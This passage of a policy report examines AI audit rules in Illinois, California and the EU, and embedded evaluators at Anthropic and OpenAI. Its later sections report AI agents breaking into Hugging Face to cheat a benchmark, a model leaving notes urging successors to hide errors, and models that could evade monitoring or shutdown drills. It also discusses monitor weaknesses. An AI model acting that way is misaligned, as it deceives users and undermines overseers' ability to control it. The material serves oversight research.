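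It can make sense to leave the word undefined, because a loan officer and a radiologist need to understand different things about an output, and a detailed rule written in 2024 would already be out of date. Standards are also easier to revise than laws. But someone independent has to decide what a vague duty requires, and no one will do that for hiring and credit tools before release.

A court could also read the Act strictly. In C-203/22, the complexity of a calculation did not excuse the firm from explaining it, and judges might say the same about interpretation under Article 14. Companies might then be unable to let a large model decide loans directly. Lenders could still comply by using a points formula instead, perhaps with some loss of accuracy.

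The same strict reading would be harder to defend for a medical scanner that finds more tumours than any system whose reasoning a doctor can follow. Good trials could justify using it, as they do for lithium. The words "appropriate and proportionate" allow the two cases to be treated differently.

The standards bodies could set a pass mark for the modest reading without waiting for better interpretability tools. They could require providers to run an experiment like the one with 200 loan applications, in which overseers must catch a minimum share of the model's errors. A system would fail if its overseers caught too few errors, even if the provider had given them a saliency map.

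## Illinois and California: required audits of frontier developers

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of the companies that train the most capable models, whereas most providers of high-risk systems in the EU will assess themselves. California regulates AI auditors but does not require any developer to hire one. A California state report of November 2026 recommends compulsory testing by licensed auditors and a power to shut models down, but these recommendations are not law.

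### What Illinois requires

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, after it passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). Its audit requirement applies to companies that use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold, and that had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers.

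From January 1, 2028, these companies must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) lists ten topics that the framework must address, including the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, the safeguards against them, the security of the weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company. Each company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards.

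Every year an outside auditor must check whether the company has complied with this part of the law. Since the law requires companies to follow their own frameworks, the auditor mostly compares what a company did with what it promised. Suppose a framework requires the company to test how much each new model can help with cyberattacks, and the head of safety must approve the release of any model that scores above 60%. If a model scores 55% and the company releases it without that approval, the auditor can confirm that the test took place, that the score was 55% and that the company kept its promise. The law does not require the auditor to repeat the test or judge whether 60% is too high.

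The same part of the law also forbids companies to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which brings the audit a little closer to examining the model itself. If a company announced that its model could not help with cyberattacks, and its own tests showed that it could, the auditor should report this. But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a company that honestly relied on weak tests would probably not be in violation.

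The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including the unredacted versions of whatever the company has published. This is outside-the-box access, because the law gives the auditor no express right to query the model or examine its weights. An auditor might still argue that checking a particular claim requires running the model. The company can also make the auditor read documents on its premises, and can forbid copying and even note-taking.

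The audit is also annual rather than tied to each release, so it is not a pre-deployment audit. A company that releases a new version every two months would release about six between audits. Before or at each release, the company must publish a report that summarises its own risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law sets no minimum for outside involvement, so a company could comply by reporting that there was none.

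### What a bad report can do

An unfavorable report cannot stop a release. The auditor must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and recommend improvements. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, who have no right to the full version under the audit clause.

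The attorney general can then sue. A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company at the $500 million threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. A company with revenues of $50 billion takes in $3 million in about half an hour. Penalties for several violations could add up, and a published finding that a company ignored its own safety rules might cost it more in lost business and lawsuits than the fines would.

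Illinois does set one condition for operating. From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, not the model's safety. The state must publish a list of the companies that have filed, which helps outsiders see which companies the law covers. By contrast, nobody outside a company can tell whether New York City's hiring law applies to it.

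### How California came to regulate auditors first

California nearly required audits two years before Illinois. In August 2024 the California Legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models hire an auditor every year, starting in January 2026, to check their compliance with the bill. The attorney general would have had access to the unredacted report. The bill would also have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. Developers would have first judged for themselves whether the risk was unreasonable, but the state could have challenged their judgement in court.

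Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In his veto message, quoted in a California State Assembly committee analysis, he accepted that bad actors should face enforceable consequences but objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He convened a group of experts, who concluded in their final report of June 2025 that the industry needed evaluation by independent outsiders.

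SB 53, the California law that followed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but it does not require independent audits. An earlier version required them from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to reduce opposition, according to another California State Assembly analysis. Illinois later adopted much the same framework requirement and added the audit requirement that California had dropped.

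A law-firm commentary on Mondaq explains two laws about the auditors themselves that Newsom signed in September 2026. From 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from selling audits of compliance with California's AI laws without registering with the state. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company within the past 12 months. Their reports must describe the audit's limitations, which is sensible because a clean result is easy to overread. SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary tier of "independent verification organisations", which must show the state that they can assess AI risks and choose suitable methods.

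Neither law makes a developer hire an auditor. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes the bill as setting minimum standards for audits under any state statute, so the rules would be ready if another law required an audit. For now, the main incentive to get an audit comes from the courts. If someone sues a company over harm from its model, the fact that it had an audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This could matter in practice, since CalMatters reports that in the week of the November report, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents.

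A legal benefit of this kind can encourage careful audits or cursory ones, depending on whether judges look at what the auditor tested or only at whether an audit took place.

### What the November report recommends

After signing the two laws, Newsom ordered state agencies to bring forward some of their deadlines and asked four outside experts to advise on stronger measures. Their advice, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18. Its main proposal is that the state, rather than the companies, should set the baseline standards, according to the state's summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

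Licensed verifiers would turn the state's standards into test procedures, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They would get "sufficient" access to the models and give regulators their unredacted findings. The state could revoke the licence of a verifier that lacked expertise or independence. The report also suggests that officials consider assigning verifiers to companies, so that companies no longer choose who examines them.

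The best-known recommendation is the emergency shutdown order, or "kill switch". Officials could issue one if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model, and if the developer could not or would not contain it. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat, and lift the order when the danger passed.

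Developers would have to prepare for such an order and let independent bodies test their preparations regularly. The tests would also check that a model cannot resist a shutdown or copy itself to other servers, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, in *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. An auditor can test much of this without understanding the model. A drill can show how quickly engineers can cut off a model's computing power and whether its agents stop running. It may not reveal whether the model tends to evade shutdowns, because a model that recognised the drill might comply only then. According to the state report, a model already running on outside servers would be hard to stop.

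The report covers only catastrophic risk, not discrimination, job losses or harm to children. Its co-authors argue that a system of credentialed auditors would also make those harms easier to assess. New York's experience gives some reason to doubt this, because most of its problems with hiring audits had little to do with auditors' lack of credentials.

None of this binds anyone until the legislature acts. Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, reported on November 26 that Newsom's administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted it passed before he leaves office. The timetable is very tight, because legislators cannot introduce new bills until December 7 and Newsom's term ends on January 4. In a regular session, the state constitution bars either house from acting on a new bill for 30 days unless three-quarters of its members vote to waive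 the rule. A special session would avoid that wait. AVERI, a non-profit that works on frontier AI auditing, has asked Newsom to call one or to use his existing powers, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). If the bill fails, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office in January, and has specifically mentioned incident reporting and shutdown authority.

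### Who wins when the evidence is inconclusive

The laws and proposals differ most in what an auditor examines and what happens afterwards. The table includes the American AI Security Act, the federal bill from the first section that would send models to the National Security Agency (NSA) before release.

| | Claim audited | Timing | Access | Evidence standard | Consequence of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
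| Illinois SB 315 (law) | The company followed the law and its own framework | Yearly from 2028 | Necessary materials, with no express right to the model | Generally accepted auditing standards; "substantial" compliance | Publication and possible fines |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | The company complied with the bill | Yearly from 2026 | Necessary unredacted materials | Best practice and state rules | Possible lawsuit by the state |
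| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (law) | The company's controls meet state law | When the company chooses | By agreement | The auditor's documented procedures | Possible weight in a lawsuit |
| California's November report (proposal) | Companies and models meet state standards | Training, development and deployment | "Sufficient" access to models | Tests that licensed verifiers derive from state standards | Findings go to regulators; shutdown only in an emergency |
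| American AI Security Act (federal bill) | The model is fit for release | Before release, for up to 60 days | The submitted model | The NSA's own review | The developer must generally carry out the NSA's recommendations |

Only the federal bill in this table has a routine gate, a point where the developer must wait for an outsider's view of the model. California's proposal would require testing before deployment, but the governor's summary gives no specific consequence for a failed test. Of the other proposals described earlier, the FRONTIER Act would require audits, and Third Way's memo and Anthropic's framework favour some kind of gate.

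A gate also needs a rule for doubtful cases, which will be common with models that nobody can fully explain. Suppose the standard allows a model to attempt sabotage in no more than one in 1,000 tasks. An auditor runs 300 realistic tasks and sees no attempt. By the calculation in the section on safety cases, the true rate could still be as high as one in 100, so the auditor cannot show whether the model meets the standard.

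If the developer needs a licence, as a drug company does, the model's release has to wait for more tests. Under the American AI Security Act, the developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline. Under an emergency power like California's, the model would stay in use, because 300 test runs without a failure are not compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. The evidence is the same in all three cases, and the outcome depends on who has to prove what. This burden of proof matters more than the wording of the technical standard, at least until someone can test the claim more easily or check it by looking inside the model.

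A regulator that blocks every model until it is proven safe may block all of them, since no one can currently prove that a model has no hidden objective, but one that acts only on proof of danger will rarely block any. A workable rule would probably vary with the claim being tested. It could put the burden of proof on the developer for dangers that tests can measure reasonably well, such as help with weapons, and ask for containment and monitoring where tests cannot settle the matter.

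### Passing with a weak framework

The checkbox objection applies especially to Illinois, because the company writes the document that the auditor checks. Suppose company A promises four weeks of outside testing before every release but stops after three. Company B promises "appropriate testing" and spends three days. The auditor has to report a deviation at company A, which may also face a fine, while company B passes. The law thus gives companies a reason to promise less. Company A can rewrite its framework to avoid trouble next year, and only has to publish the change with a justification within 30 days.

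An accountant checks a company's books against accounting rules that the company did not write, but an Illinois auditor who finds a developer's framework too weak has no outside rule to cite, apart from the list of topics the framework must address. The usual comparison with accounting hides this difference. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised on the Illinois bill, likens AI auditors to the big accounting firms that verify companies' financial records. It also cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron, as proof that one fraud can destroy an auditor. The case also shows that an auditor with a great deal to lose can still approve false accounts.

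Even so, checking a company's promises has some value. Outsiders now mostly have to take a company's word that it follows its framework. If the framework says that nobody can copy a model's weights without a second person's approval, and an auditor finds 40 engineers who can, the auditor would have made an important finding without tracing any outputs. California's report responds to dozens of incidents in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. An auditor can inspect how a company builds and monitors such environments. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority.

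Publication limits developers' incentive to promise little, because customers, journalists and rival companies can compare a vague framework with others. This pressure is uneven, since a bank choosing a model may read the frameworks but most chatbot users will not.

Defenders can also argue that weak requirements are a first step. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, sets out this case for SB 53. AI changes so fast that an early rule may lock in the wrong policy, while a late one leaves people exposed to harm. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions but makes them disclose evidence, which lawmakers can use to write better rules. One co-author, Tino Cuéllar, has since become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, but that does not affect whether the argument is sound. California went from a disclosure law to a proposal for state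 standards in about 14 months, which gives the argument some support.

That record also shows a weakness in the argument, because the proposal followed a series of alarming incidents and it is hard to tell how much the disclosures contributed. From 2029, Illinois must publish a yearly report with any changes it recommends to the law, but its officials will be learning from audit reports that companies have redacted. If legislators want audits to show them where the rules are too weak, they should at least get the unredacted versions, as SB 1047 provided and the November report recommends.

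State standards would answer the checkbox objection more directly, because company B could no longer pass by promising almost nothing. An earlier draft of SB 813 would have created a commission to write minimum standards for legal compliance and more advanced standards for safety, according to a California State Assembly analysis. But state standards could demand more than auditors can establish. An Illinois auditor can do the whole job without knowing how a model works, whereas a Californian verifier applying the standard "the model must not deceive its developer" would face every difficulty that auditors had with planted objectives. The state could reduce that risk by writing standards for things that verifiers can measure, and by requiring verifiers to show how many planted faults they catch before it licenses them.

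### Cost, delay and the supply of auditors

Albergotti (2026), in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, reports doubts about whether AI oversight is possible or affordable, and thinks that laws such as SB 813 become outdated almost immediately. The Illinois law is less likely than most to become outdated because it prescribes no tests, but for the same reason a weak framework can pass. California's report leaves the tests to licensed verifiers, who can change them without a new law, in an attempt to avoid both problems. Gillian Hadfield, one of the four experts, has long argued for this kind of division of labour.

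Some evidence supports the cost objection. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the agents' behaviour used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. The companies covered by the Illinois audit rule can afford that, since it is 0.08% of the smallest one's revenue, but a non-profit auditor without free credits may not be able to. A law that requires thorough testing therefore has to specify who pays for the computing and how to keep that funding from influencing the result.

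California's report suggests a surcharge on auditors' fees to fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service. The service could help researchers who cannot afford large experiments. But because the surcharge would rise with the auditor's bill, it would give companies another reason to keep audits small, unless the state sets their scope.

No release has to wait for the Illinois audit, but delay is a fair objection to a rule that makes releases wait for one. If a company releases a version every two months and each waits 30 days for a review, a version is under review half the time. The wait would be shorter if auditors worked alongside the developer during training, as California proposes, and gave small updates a lighter check. The lighter check would have the same weakness as the EU Code's exception for similar models.

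The supply of auditors may be the tightest limit on these audits. Suppose eight companies each release six models a year, and each release needs as much work as the outside review of DeepMind's safety case, which took about four person-months. That makes 48 reviews and 192 person-months, or 16 people working full time for a year. But that review only examined documents. Running tests, searching for hidden objectives and checking the company's controls could easily take several times as long. The people who can do this work are also those AI companies most want to hire.

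Lawmakers can save some of that effort by avoiding duplicate audits. SB 813 requires the state to let companies reuse earlier audits that met similar requirements, after a check for gaps. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law in place of compliance with its own if the federal law requires equivalent audits. Virginia is at an earlier stage and has asked a legislative commission to recommend how to license auditors. If each state has its own licence and tests, the added paperwork will leave the same few experts less time to examine the models.

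## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The first audits under the Illinois law are more than a year away, but Anthropic and OpenAI already have a few embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. The companies were not legally required to invite them and chose whom to invite. These evaluators can see far more than someone who tests only the finished model, but they are no better at explaining how it produces an output. The arrangement therefore tests how far wider access can make up for the missing explanation.

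### Why testing the finished model can come too late

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, argues that outside testing is meaningful only if the evaluators are embedded. Apollo plans to follow OpenAI's models through training, evaluation and use inside the company (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

The best-known example supporting this approach is from July 2026, when agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was evaluating them. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. An audit that begins when a model is ready for customers would not have covered this internal test.

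Some faults also develop during training and may be hard to see afterwards. Apollo and OpenAI had already found that, as reward-based training continues, models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what the user asked for. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide errors from users.

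Suppose testers give a model the same programming tasks at five points in its training, and it cheats in 2%, 6%, 15%, 30% and finally 1% of attempts. An auditor who tests only the finished model would miss that training was pushing it towards cheating until something changed near the end. The developer may have fixed the fault, or the model may have learned to cheat only when it does not suspect a test. An auditor with all five results couldn't tell which from those results alone, but would know to investigate what changed between the fourth and fifth tests.

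The final test still matters, because customers get the final model and later training may have removed an earlier fault. Brundage and colleagues propose combining periodic reviews of slow-changing things, such as a company's safety culture, with extra reviews after a release or a serious incident and automatic monitoring of things that change daily. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is an example of a periodic review. METR assessed whole companies, including their most capable internal models, and plans to do so again at intervals that don't depend on releases.

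### The terms at the two companies

On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators "employee-like access", and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo, METR, Goodfire and the non-profit research lab Transluce.

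Details of Anthropic's terms come mainly from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. OpenAI's terms differ between assessors. Apollo and Transluce have described theirs most fully, Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI |
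|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people, with ongoing access | Apollo: six people for four months. Transluce: six weeks from early December |
| What they can see | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors can | Selected models, tests and records that bear on the agreed questions |
| What the company withholds | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Apollo: material that OpenAI holds back for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not for being unfavourable |
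| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to treat the team as colleagues | Apollo: only employees whom OpenAI has approved |
| Conclusions | No company veto | The assessors write their own |
| Redactions | Only in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can object publicly | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, and the assessors can explain how they affect the conclusions |

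Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it says it will generally try to share details when there is a strong reason. It also prevents METR researchers who work with it on other projects from seeing what the six-person embedded team sees.

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more access and will report which requests OpenAI refused, but it is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is awkward because the programme responds to an incident inside the company. However, Transluce's full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so someone other than the management will read them.

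Apollo can publish what OpenAI staff say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for a weekend, for example, Apollo could check the logs and report any gap it found. If it found no other evidence and OpenAI declined to confirm the engineer's account, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions.

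Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* also reports OpenAI's reply that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms do not meet Altman's promise.

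That criticism seems right about the promise, but narrow terms have one advantage. Apollo has to reach a conclusion on four claims that everyone can read in advance.

### Apollo's four claims

*Training did not incentivise subversion.* Subversion here means working against the methods a developer uses to align or control a model or its successors. Apollo will have records of training runs, including the rewards. These would refute the claim if they showed, for example, that 200 attempts in which the model secretly altered a test earned an average reward of 0.9, while honest attempts at the same tasks averaged 0.6. If the dishonest attempts earned less, the records would support the claim, but only for the kinds of subversion that Apollo had recognised in them.

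*Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion.* In red teaming, people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. One clear case of subversion would refute the claim. Finding none supports it only to the extent that the tests were strong and the model did not recognise them as tests. Apollo could show that its tests are strong by running them on a model trained to subvert its controls. It can also test earlier versions of the evaluated model from the same training run, which may recognise tests less often.

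*Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.* This is the closest of the four claims to an ordinary audit question because it concerns past events. One confirmed attempt would refute it, but Apollo cannot confirm it by reading a sample of the logs. If Apollo read 3,000 random sessions out of ten million and found nothing, there could still be 10,000 attempts, or one in every 1,000 sessions. Apollo therefore depends on automatic monitors to search the rest, and on the logs being complete.

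METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, examined OpenAI's monitoring this summer. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers have not verified this. When the same two organisations investigated the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

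*Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.* Testing this claim requires examples of subversion, and if the other claims are true, Apollo will find few or none in OpenAI's records. Someone would have to create them, for instance by training a model to sabotage a task, and then check whether a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning detects the sabotage. A single act of sabotage with innocent-looking reasoning would be strong evidence against the claim. A high detection rate would support it, although a model trained to sabotage may reveal more in its reasoning than one that developed the behavior without such training.

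The claim about reasoning also matters for the claim about internal use. If monitors find subversion mainly by reading what models write, and models can subvert without writing about it, then a search of the logs that finds no subversion is much weaker evidence that none occurred.

### What Goodfire's work adds

None of this evidence explains how the model produces an output. Of OpenAI's four assessors, Goodfire comes closest to studying this, because its interpretability researchers will analyse models' internal activity during training runs.

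Goodfire could, for example, compare successive versions of an OpenAI model, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and notice that a feature related to the grader keeps growing. Behavioural tests of those versions may look normal. Apollo or METR could then search the training records from the same period for attempts to please the grader at the user's expense. Goodfire's finding would be a lead, as internal features were for the teams that searched for a planted objective. But it would come while OpenAI could still change the training.

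If OpenAI adjusted the training until the feature disappeared, the model might keep the behaviour and represent it differently. OpenAI could reduce that risk by reserving some internal measurements for checking the model and never training against them.

Goodfire's role is also less like an auditor's than the other evaluators' roles are. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but a company that a client might buy has a financial reason to stay on good terms with that client.

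### The four assurance levels

How much confidence all this access justifies depends on what the evaluators still have to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on this basis with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on the company's information and can speak mainly about one system. At the higher levels, the auditor assumes less and examines the whole company. Roughly, they compare as follows:

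| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | What the audit can rule out | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of the company's own information | Failures that a limited search would have found | Limited access, perhaps for a few weeks |
| AAL-2 | That the company's records are genuine and reasonably complete | Errors in the company's reported tests, or a release that broke its own rules | Non-public records, internal tests and staff across the company |
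| AAL-3 | Much less | Many faults that show only inside the models | White-box access to all models and thorough interpretability research |
| AAL-4 | Nothing important that the company could fake | Materially significant deception by the company | Ways to check the company's evidence without relying on its word |

Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. They want the most advanced companies to reach AAL-2 soon. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

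METR's access at Anthropic looks like AAL-2, because it covers much of the company and makes METR less dependent on what Anthropic chooses to tell it. OpenAI's assessors have equally deep access to some material, but only for particular questions. Neither arrangement reaches AAL-3. Anthropic withholds the architecture, and that would be hard to reconcile with white-box access to every model.

AAL-4 would require more than better interpretability. If a company showed its auditors a well-behaved model but ran a different one internally, the auditors would need a way to confirm which model was running on the company's computers and to detect deleted logs. Embedded evaluators make this deception more likely to be discovered, since any employee might mention the other model, but they can't rule it out. Discovery becomes less likely if evaluators can interview only people on an approved list.

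The pilots also show roughly how much staff time outside evaluation takes. Apollo's six people spent four months on four claims. That is 24 person-months, six times the work that went into the outside review of DeepMind's safety case. METR separately studied one main question at one company, how fast Anthropic's research is speeding up. That study took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, or a little over six person-months, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

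### Who pays and who chooses

Under Anthropic's conditions, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies have given it access and free use of their models. Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI either, but OpenAI will cover its computing costs.

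Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic will pay for Faculty's work directly. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture does not meet. Accenture has a commercial interest in Anthropic's success, even if Faculty's staff do excellent work.

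An evaluator who takes no money can still depend on the company for access. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators, and OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

METR and Redwood are unusually open about this pressure. They stood by their findings on the Hugging Face incident, praised the access that OpenAI eventually provided, and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators after future incidents had affected their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting the report. Their acknowledgement is direct evidence that evaluators' dependence on access can influence a report even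 when nobody pays them to write it.

SE Gyges (2026) criticises METR in particular in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR on these grounds, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR has.

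The objection about authority is the strongest, because it would apply to any evaluator Anthropic invited. The objection about social ties is harder to act on, since few people have the expertise and many of them have worked together. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods when people move between industry and auditing, disclosure of financial relationships, and standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. OpenAI's protocols include the first two in some form. Companies will have an incentive to shop around as long as they choose their own evaluators, and only an outside body that assigned evaluators could remove it.

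### Who may publish

In September Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Yet two people familiar with the contract talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as late as October 5. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to their rivals. One person said the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at another lab at the same time.

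Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it did not want approval over the full text and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

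Anthropic's final terms do treat old and new partners differently. The company is setting up three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more, can publish without approval and can publicly object to redactions. METR is in the highest tier, with similar publication rights and access similar to an employee's. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, starts in the lowest tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

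It is reasonable to make a new evaluator earn trust before it can read everything. Making it wait for permission to publish is less reasonable, because an evaluator that hopes to move to a higher tier has a reason to soften criticism in its early reports. Anthropic could protect its secrets through redactions alone, as it does with METR.

OpenAI's terms for outside evaluators have improved in one respect. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report on their summer review of its monitoring, but they agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. By November, Apollo and Transluce had secured the right to explain the effect of redactions, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". This lets readers of a redacted report learn how much evidence is missing, even if they cannot check that evidence.

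### Whether six people are enough

When Anthropic announced its arrangement, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". In comments collected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he pointed out that employee-level access gives the team as many documents as an employee gets, and that the team also has to design its own tests. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Krell replied that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure.

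The numbers support him if the six try to read everything. Suppose a company's agents produce 100,000 transcripts every working day, one of which contains an attempt at sabotage. If six people each read for eight hours a day, at five minutes a transcript, they get through 576, about 0.6% of the total. Over 80 working days, they would have about a 37% chance of finding at least one of the 80 attempts.

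Six people can do much better by testing the company's controls. They could stage 50 violations, slip them into the agents' work and count how many the monitors catch. If the monitors caught only 20, the evaluators would have an important finding within days, and they would know that the company's claim to have seen no sabotage was weak evidence that none had occurred. They would need permission to run the exercise and access to the results, but not an explanation of the models' outputs.

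But the six still have to choose which controls to test. Krell expects some things to go unreviewed and wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted alongside him, is more enthusiastic and hopes the arrangement will become standard. If it did, the shortage of qualified auditors would worsen, since METR already has teams or assessments at both companies.

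### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence contains the only commitment on outside auditors that covers most of the leading American developers. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the one-page document in late September 2026. One of its four safety measures is a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess safety practices, as quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

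The accord is voluntary, though Trump has called it "morally binding", and it does not specify how the reviews should work. A company could keep the pledge by inviting METR to work in its offices for years or by hiring a consultant to read its safety policy for a week. The accord does not require anyone to publish the result or respond to it. In the terms of the first section, it specifies a kind of auditor but lets the company decide the claim, the standard, the evidence and the consequence.

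The pledge may still have had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord. But OpenAI was also facing a lawsuit from California and had Altman's earlier promise to keep, so it is hard to tell how much the accord contributed. Mowshowitz suspects the accord gave OpenAI a weaker promise to point to.

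### What evaluators have found so far

OpenAI's new assessors have only begun work, and Transluce does not start until December. The most detailed findings so far come from METR's study of Anthropic, published on November 5. This study began earlier than the embedded evaluators' work and is separate from it, according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But METR's researchers had similarly deep access, including interviews with staff and test scores for unreleased models.

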